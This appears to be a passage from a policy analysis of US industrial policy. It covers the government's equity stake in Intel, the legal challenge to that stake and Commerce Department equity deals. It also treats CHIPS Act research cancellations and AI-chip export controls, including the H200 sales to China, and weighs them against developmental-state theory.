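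Trump said that the United States had paid nothing for the shares, while Intel called them an $8.9 billion investment. Trump was closer to the truth about the cash, since the government had already promised Intel the money, and Intel had submitted claims for $850 million of it as already earned. But in exchange for the shares, the government gave up its power to make Intel build the factories.

The deal has done very well as an investment so far. The government's stake was worth about $44.6 billion on July 15, 2026. Intel's shares then fell almost 29 percent in one day in late October, and on November 27 the stake was worth close to $25 billion, still nearly three times the grants the government exchanged for it. Other shareholders have since sued Intel, accusing it of concealing a slowdown in computer sales while it raised $23 billion in new stock, according to The Straits Times' *Intel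 sued by shareholders following 29% stock plunge* (2026).

### Whether the government may own the shares

Richard Paisner, an Intel shareholder, sued the board and the Commerce Department in March 2026. His *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (Paisner, 2026) argues that no law lets the government acquire stock in Intel, that the contract is therefore void, and that the board gave in to extortion. It also accuses the directors of benefiting personally from the deal, because the government must vote its shares with them. Paisner wants the court to cancel the shares.

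Intel's lawyers reply that the board did negotiate and won better terms, including immediate release of the grants. The Justice Department, which is representing Commerce, argues that the CHIPS Act explicitly permits such a deal, according to TechSpot. Commerce moved the case from a Delaware state court to federal court in April, according to Bloomberg Law's *Intel’s Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026), and a judge will hear it on December 10, 2026.

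Outside experts disagree about the law too. Taylor-Kale (2026), in *Trump administration's dealing in companies is on shaky ground*, notes that Congress has given only a few agencies the power to buy equity, including the Small Business Administration and the government's development bank, but not Commerce. Tierney (2025), in *Intel and the New State Capitalism*, notes that Congress did not adopt an amendment to the CHIPS Act, proposed by Senators Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren, that would have required equity stakes. This suggests that the Act does not authorize such stakes but does not prove it, since Congress can decline to require something without forbidding it. Intel warned investors that a court or a later administration could find the deal void.

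By mid-2026, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Washington’s Growing Portfolio* had counted 29 federal deals involving direct ownership since January 2025, worth $26.5 billion in total. The Commerce Department made 16 of them. *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026) reports that by November the government held stakes in 40 companies, in fields including critical minerals, quantum computers and nuclear energy.

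Klaassen's article describes the government's equity stakes as bids for control. Tierney objects, on the contrary, that Washington put public money into Intel and gave up any say in how the company uses it. Tierney is right about the contract, but the government had plenty of influence over Intel before it owned any shares, because it was withholding the grants and the president was calling for the chief executive to resign. Shapiro also advised Intel to consider the value of the administration's support, including with customers. That kind of influence does not depend on voting rights, and no contract limits it.

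### The argument over what kind of policy this is

In *The Return of Industrial Policy and the No-Longer Hidden Developmental State*, Maggor argues that Biden's laws marked the emergence of a new American developmental state with three distinguishing features. The state targeted particular industries, regions and communities (directionality). It tied support to social goals and could discipline firms (conditionality). People also fought openly over the policy (politicization).

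The CHIPS Act fits two of these well. Congress chose an industry, and the Commerce Department chose projects within it, giving most weight to economic and national security. The policy was also political. Trump told Congress in March 2025 that the Act was "a horrible, horrible thing," but signed the larger tax credit into law a few months later.

Conditionality is the weak point. The original contracts had real conditions, but the government waived them for Intel, the most important test so far of whether it would enforce them. In South Korea, by contrast, Shinjin's owners lost their car business, while the state kept the business going. Maggor could fairly answer that Biden's officials wrote the conditions and Trump's removed them. But Intel's contract was only nine months old when the government waived them, and a state that cannot make its conditions outlast an election will struggle to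 discipline companies whose factories take five years or more to build.

Maggor is arguing partly against critics, the best known being the economist Daniela Gabor, who say that Biden's policies merely de-risked private investment. That description fits the tax credit well but the original grants less well, because a company had to spend its own money first and got nothing for a milestone it missed. The Intel deal moved the grants closer to de-risking by paying the company without requiring it to finish anything. Tierney goes further, saying the deal socializes risk while privatizing control and returns. The claim about returns looks wrong, given a public stake worth about $25 billion.

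Andrew Schrank defends Biden's approach in *Can Industrial Policy Still Do Big Things?* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026). He argues that it aimed at "predistribution," which means shaping how markets distribute income instead of correcting the result with taxes and welfare. That is why the conditions covered wages and childcare, while Korea's had covered exports. The Wall Street Journal's editorial board complained that such rules turned industry into "indentured servants of progressive social policy." Schrank replies that the rules did not deter companies, since more than 200 had applied for grants by May 2023.

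This is a good reply to the claim that the conditions made the program unworkable, but it does not show that they achieved much. By April 2026 Commerce had paid four companies a total of $11.2 million for workforce activities, less than a thousandth of the total paid out. It had also renegotiated workforce terms with nine companies, and the changes included dropping childcare requirements. Officials cannot judge from childcare whether a company is good at making things, as they could from exports in Korea. The production milestones came closer to measuring that, but Intel no longer has to meet them.

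Free-market critics object to the discretion itself. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argues that markets need "general rules to function properly, not personalized bargains." The notes of Shapiro's call are strong evidence for this argument. In June, another Cato Institute (2026) commentary warned that Republicans who accepted Trump's stakes would have trouble opposing Sanders, who wants the government to own half of the largest AI companies. The objection is weaker against the original grants, which Commerce awarded under published criteria, and weaker still against the tax credit. It also leaves open what to do when the market does not supply something the military needs. Taylor-Kale, a former Pentagon official, gives the example of rare earth magnets, which the United States once exported and now depends on China for. Taylor-Kale would still allow equity stakes, but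 would have Congress decide when the government may take them and would ban conflicts of interest.

Mazzucato's position is the hardest to classify because the Intel deal gave the public the share in a company's gains that she wants but weakened the government's power to steer the company toward public goals. The deal also put the Commerce Department's independence at risk, because the department now owns a large stake in Intel while deciding how much to help Intel's competitors.

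### The five questions

1. Does the state choose a direction? Before August 2025 it did, since Congress picked chips and Commerce picked the projects. It still does, but the direction now includes mines and magnets, and the tax credit continues to leave the choice of project to companies.

2. Is there a capable agency with embedded autonomy? The CHIPS office could analyze a company's costs and profits and negotiate detailed contracts, which is a good part of what Evans had in mind. Its independence looks much weaker since the Intel deal, which followed a presidential demand and a presidential deadline.

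3. Does the government hold firms to conditions? The original contracts did so on paper, with payment by milestone and a threat of clawback. Most companies still have those terms. Intel, the largest recipient, does not.

4. Is the policy visible and contested? Yes, in both periods. The terms of individual deals are another matter, since some of the newer equity agreements are confidential.

5. Does the public share the returns? Hardly at all before August 2025, because Commerce designed upside sharing to get honest forecasts and did not expect it to bring in money. Since then the government has held shares worth billions, though it has yet to say when it would sell them, and a court could still cancel the Intel stake.

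## Chip research money and AI compute policy

The CHIPS Act's $11 billion for chip research was the part of the law closest to the network Block described, because Congress wanted chipmakers, universities and public agencies to work together on shared technical problems. Most of that plan is now gone, and the Commerce Department is investing in individual companies instead. The government influences AI compute (the chips, data centers and power used to train and run AI models) most strongly through rules about who may buy chips.

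### The research center and its predecessor

The law requires Commerce to set up a National Semiconductor Technology Center, a consortium of companies and agencies that does advanced research and builds prototypes. The precedent was Sematech, the chipmakers' consortium of the 1980s. Susannah Glickman, in a history of technology policy for the AI Now Institute, writes that Sematech was explicitly modeled on Japan's MITI. One of Sematech's clearer effects was to let makers of chipmaking equipment build to one set of specifications for the whole industry instead of a different set for each customer. Block would call this facilitation. It is less clear whether Sematech also revived the industry. Clinton's officials thought it had helped, but they also credited American pressure on Japan to open its market.

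Commerce awarded $7.4 billion to Natcast, a nonprofit created to run the new center. According to GAO, Natcast signed up 200 companies and academic institutions and planned three shared facilities. It gave $825 million to another nonprofit, NY Creates, for a laboratory where members could work on extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest patterns on chips. In Arizona, members could have tested new materials and devices before full-scale production. Such a facility matters most to start-ups, which rarely have their own fab.

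In August 2025 Commerce told Natcast that its award was void. Federal law forbids agencies to establish a corporation that acts as an agency unless Congress specifically authorizes it, and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel had concluded that Natcast was such a corporation. The office had earlier told Commerce that Natcast was legal, but said it had since found errors in that earlier reasoning. Natcast laid off its entire staff and closed the next month. Commerce recovered most of the money, but not $64.1 million in closing costs.

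The legal opinion does not explain the other cancellations. In December 2025 Commerce ended a $285 million award for an institute on digital twins, which are computer models of a factory that engineers can use to improve the real one. Officials told GAO that the institute did not fit the administration's priorities. In all, Commerce canceled awards worth $7.8 billion.

A third program was meant to improve advanced packaging, the techniques for connecting chips so that they work together. One recipient of a $100 million award kept meeting its milestones from May 2025 to February 2026, but Commerce stopped paying, and the recipient eventually stopped work. This reverses the Korean model, in which firms had to perform to keep government support.

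Commerce had spent $506.8 million by GAO's count, about 5 percent of the research money. About $347 million went to 65 projects in NIST's own laboratories. Commerce plans to continue these projects, which have led to work on 25 technical standards. It paid award recipients $16.1 million, much less than the $79.2 million it spent on administration.

Commerce also lost many of its ties to the industry, which left its officials less embedded, in Evans's sense. Natcast's 200 members and the digital-twin institute's 100 or more lost their consortia. In November 2025 Commerce let its advisory committee of industry and academic experts lapse, and NIST closed a group that shared data on chip measurement.

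### Buying into companies

In September 2025 Commerce replaced the canceled programs with an open call for proposals. The amended call, NIST's *Broad Agency Announcement* (2026), invites chip research related to AI, quantum technology and biotechnology, among other fields. It resembles one of Block's windows because American companies, universities and laboratories can submit ideas at any time until September 2029, though a project's budget should be at least $10 million. NIST funds longer projects one phase at a time, and money for the next phase depends on performance and on whether the work still fits the office's priorities.

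The April 2026 amendment added an investment fund, through which officials can invest in a company without funding a specific research project. Applicants describe their business, finances and owners, and explain how an investment would serve national and economic security. The law calls for an investment fund, but in partnership with the private sector, which Commerce had not consulted. It is also hard to hold a company to milestones when the money is not tied to a project. Whether it funds a project or invests through the fund, Commerce may ask for shares, warrants, patent licenses or royalties in return.

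The Department of Commerce now routinely takes equity in the companies it funds. It took a stake in SandboxAQ, which uses AI to search for new materials, in return for a $500 million award. In May 2026 it signed letters of intent worth $2.013 billion with nine quantum computing companies, again in exchange for shares. Those companies are pursuing rival designs, including ones based on trapped ions, superconducting circuits and particles of light. Funding rival designs resembles DARPA's use of competing teams, although IBM alone would get about half the money.

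The clearest example for AI came in July, when the Department of Commerce (2026) announced letters of intent worth $874 million with seven suppliers of computing technology. GlobalFoundries could receive up to $300 million for equipment that uses light to move data between AI processors. Kepler could receive $245 million for a new kind of memory, and Multibeam $140 million for technology to stack and connect chips. The other four would share $189 million for work including a low-energy processor and a way to detect counterfeit parts. Commerce would take a non-controlling minority stake in each company. It had to complete further checks before making final awards.

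In *US Chips Policy Gains In Intelligence*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), Cytera (2026) welcomes the change, arguing that AI now depends on memory, packaging and data links as much as on smaller transistors, and that modest sums can attract private capital at these bottlenecks. That is a good argument for the choice of technologies. Cytera also says that the funding avoids permanent state ownership. This is harder to accept because Commerce plans to hold shares in all seven companies and its announcement gives no date for selling them.

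GAO was more critical, finding that Commerce had no detailed plan for meeting the law's requirements and had not explained how its new awards fit the programs Congress created. Commerce now intends to run the technology center itself. As of May 2026, its officials had not discussed this with the Defense Department, the Energy Department or the National Science Foundation, all of which are supposed to take part. Commerce agreed with GAO's recommendations to write the missing plans.

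Cytera and GAO could both be right, because they are judging different things. Kepler's memory may prove very useful, but the award mainly helps Kepler. A shared laboratory would also have helped its competitors. The new approach keeps what Block calls targeted resourcing but gives up much of the brokering and facilitation.

The sums are also small for this industry. Stargate, a data-center venture that OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced at the White House in January 2025, planned to spend $500 billion over four years. At that rate, it would spend $874 million in about two and a half days and the equivalent of the Act's whole research budget in about a month.

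### Export controls and the cut of Nvidia's sales

Export controls cost the government little but can determine who can use the best chips. The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent computing power from data centers in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports, issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) to close that gap. The rule took effect on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

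Exporters now need a license to send advanced AI chips to a data center if they know it will supply significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a license to continue. Chip sellers and data centers must also investigate who owns their customers.

The rule adds a separate license requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports. The stated aim is security, but the exemption also gives American cloud companies an advantage over local competitors in those five countries.

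Policy on somewhat older chips has changed repeatedly. The administration halted sales of Nvidia's H20 to China in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. That August, Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from those sales. In January 2026, Commerce began considering licenses for the more powerful H200. Exporters had to certify that there was enough supply in the United States, have the chips tested there by a third party, and check their customers, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*.

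The government took 25 percent of H200 sales to China, collecting the money as a tariff by having the chips pass through the United States on the way (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). It probably used this route because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. In July a Commerce official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached China (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). Sales then rose to $2.4 billion in one quarter before Nvidia stopped shipping in November (Betz, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, 2026). A 25 percent tariff on that amount would be about $600 million, more than Commerce had spent on the Act's research programs in four years.

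This arrangement gave the public an awkward return, because the government earned more when Nvidia sold more chips to the country whose access to them it was trying to limit.

The licensing staff's independence is also in doubt. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. The bureau did not write the much stricter November rule, which its own *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026) reports that a Council on Foreign Relations fellow had never seen that happen before. The bureau may still have given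 technical advice, but a classic developmental agency would have written its own rule.

### Tariffs, federal land and the Genesis Mission

Trump's January 2026 order imposing a tariff on H200s exempted chips imported for use in American data centers, so it did not raise the cost of AI compute at home. The order also raised the possibility of wider chip tariffs later, with relief for companies that invest in American production. Such relief would be a form of conditionality, because companies would have to invest to get the lower tax.

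The government offers data center developers land and faster permits. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to speed up environmental reviews for large projects and to make federal sites available. The Energy Department chose four of its own sites, in Idaho, Kentucky, South Carolina and Tennessee. Private developers are expected to pay for the buildings and equipment. Trump's order also revoked a January 2025 order by Biden. That order would have required developers on federal land to bring new clean power into service and to plan to use some American-made chips. It came closer to the developmental model because it made access to federal land conditional on support for other industries. Trump's order mostly removes obstacles to investments that companies already want to make.

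The Genesis Mission looks more like Block's network. Trump created it in November 2025 and told the Energy Department to combine its laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into a shared platform for AI research. The department signed agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Google and Nvidia, that commit them to working together but not to any particular result. That December it announced about $320 million for the effort, less than Stargate planned to spend in a day. But the government also contributes decades of laboratory data and the scientists who understand it, which companies cannot easily buy.

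### Developmental state or economic statecraft?

Some scholars think the developmental-state label doesn't fit these policies. Weiss and Thurbon (2021), in *Developmental State or Economic Statecraft*, complain that the concept has lost its theoretical and historical grounding. Researchers report that developmental states are disappearing in East Asia and multiplying in places like the United States. Weiss and Thurbon prefer to ask what a government is trying to achieve and which outside pressures drive it. A developmental state aims to build up its country's economy, while economic statecraft, as they use the term, promotes technology to stay ahead of a rival. They note that a wish to export more largely guides even South Korea's arms policy, whereas in the United States military concerns often shape support for commercial technology.

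They also doubt Block's contrast between American networks and East Asian ministries. They think it holds only for an earlier period, and that South Korea today could just as easily be called a networked developmental state.

Export controls fit their account of the United States very well. Korea used exports to test whether firms deserved support, while Washington has told one of its most successful exporters to give up customers. That makes sense as a way to slow China down, but not as a way to help American industry grow. The H200 deal fits neither model, since it supplied China in return for a fee.

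The research program is harder to classify. Congress wanted it to strengthen both the economy and national security, and a better packaging technique would be useful even if China had no chip industry. Fear of a rival can also coexist with development, since South Korea and Taiwan built their industries while facing hostile neighbors.

Glickman describes a case in which the two motives were closely mixed. In 1983, amid alarm about Japan, Congress funded the Strategic Computing Initiative, a large military program for AI and advanced computing. Robert Cooper, then DARPA's director, had visited Japan and concluded that the country was far behind. He later admitted using the Japanese threat "unabashedly" in private talks with members of Congress. Officials used the rivalry partly to sell research they wanted anyway, so the government's stated reasons are not always a reliable guide to its aims.

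*Confronting the Developmental State*, a thesis on American trade policy, describes a related contradiction from those years. Americans dismissed industrial policy as impractical at home but considered it effective and dangerous when East Asian governments practiced it. The United States responded with a tougher trade policy. With today's export controls, Washington still restricts trade in response to another country's industrial policy, but it now subsidizes its own industry as well.

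Glickman sees the CHIPS Act as a continuation of older policy, in which the government supports technology companies and the military helps set the direction. The record supports this, but the politics have changed considerably. The first Bush administration dismissed DARPA's director, Craig Fields, after the agency bought a $4 million stake in a chip company. By contrast, in July 2026 the Commerce Department announced planned stakes in seven companies on one day.

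Glickman's history also lends some support, at least for the 1990s, to Wade's claim that the developmental state was hidden on purpose. After Republicans won Congress in 1994, their attacks on technology programs "forced industrial planners to hide their work," and the Clinton administration ran what Glickman calls a shadow policy for the information sector.

### Proposals for public stakes in AI companies

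So far the government has bought stakes mainly in suppliers. In June 2026 politicians began to discuss taking stakes in the companies that build AI models. Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50 percent tax on the largest of these companies, payable in stock, with a public fund to distribute the gains. Trump was discussing voluntary stakes, according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom*, and said he and Sanders were not far apart on the economics.

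Sanders and Trump differ greatly on control. Sanders wants the government to have voting shares and equal representation on company boards so that it could block decisions it considers harmful. Trump spoke of making Americans partners in the AI boom. Mazzucato's argument supports both public returns and public direction, and only Sanders's plan clearly offers both.

Axios calculates that 2 percent of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, more than the CHIPS Act's factory and research funds combined. A stake of that size would give the government a strong reason to help the company grow. *Trump Opened the Door for Sanders's Sovereign Wealth Fund* (DeHaven 2026) compares the government to a referee with money on one of the teams, since it also regulates, investigates and buys from these companies. The comparison applies to both proposals. Nonvoting shares would limit what officials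 could demand as owners, but officials would still have an interest in the share price when they decide on export licenses or safety rules.

### The five questions

1. Does the state choose a direction? Yes. Officials favor AI and quantum technology in research and try to keep advanced computing power from China. But the research priorities changed with the administration, and private companies still decide most of what gets built at home.

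2. Is there a capable agency with embedded autonomy? NIST and the Energy Department's laboratories have plenty of technical skill. But Commerce has cut many of its ties to the chip industry, and its export bureau had to issue a major rule that others wrote.

3. Does the government hold firms to conditions? Export licenses come with strict ones, though they mostly restrict what companies may sell and to whom. Research awards can depend on performance, but money from the investment fund does not have to pay for a specific project. Federal land now comes with fewer obligations than Biden planned.

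4. Is the policy visible and contested? Export controls are. The House has passed a bill on remote access to chips, and senators want Congress to review sales to China, according to Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*. The research programs are less visible, and it took an audit to set out in one place what Commerce had canceled and what it still owed Congress.

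5. Does the public share the returns? Increasingly, through shares in research companies and, for a time, the tariff on Nvidia's sales to China. But some of the equity terms are secret, and most of the new stakes depend on technologies that may never sell.
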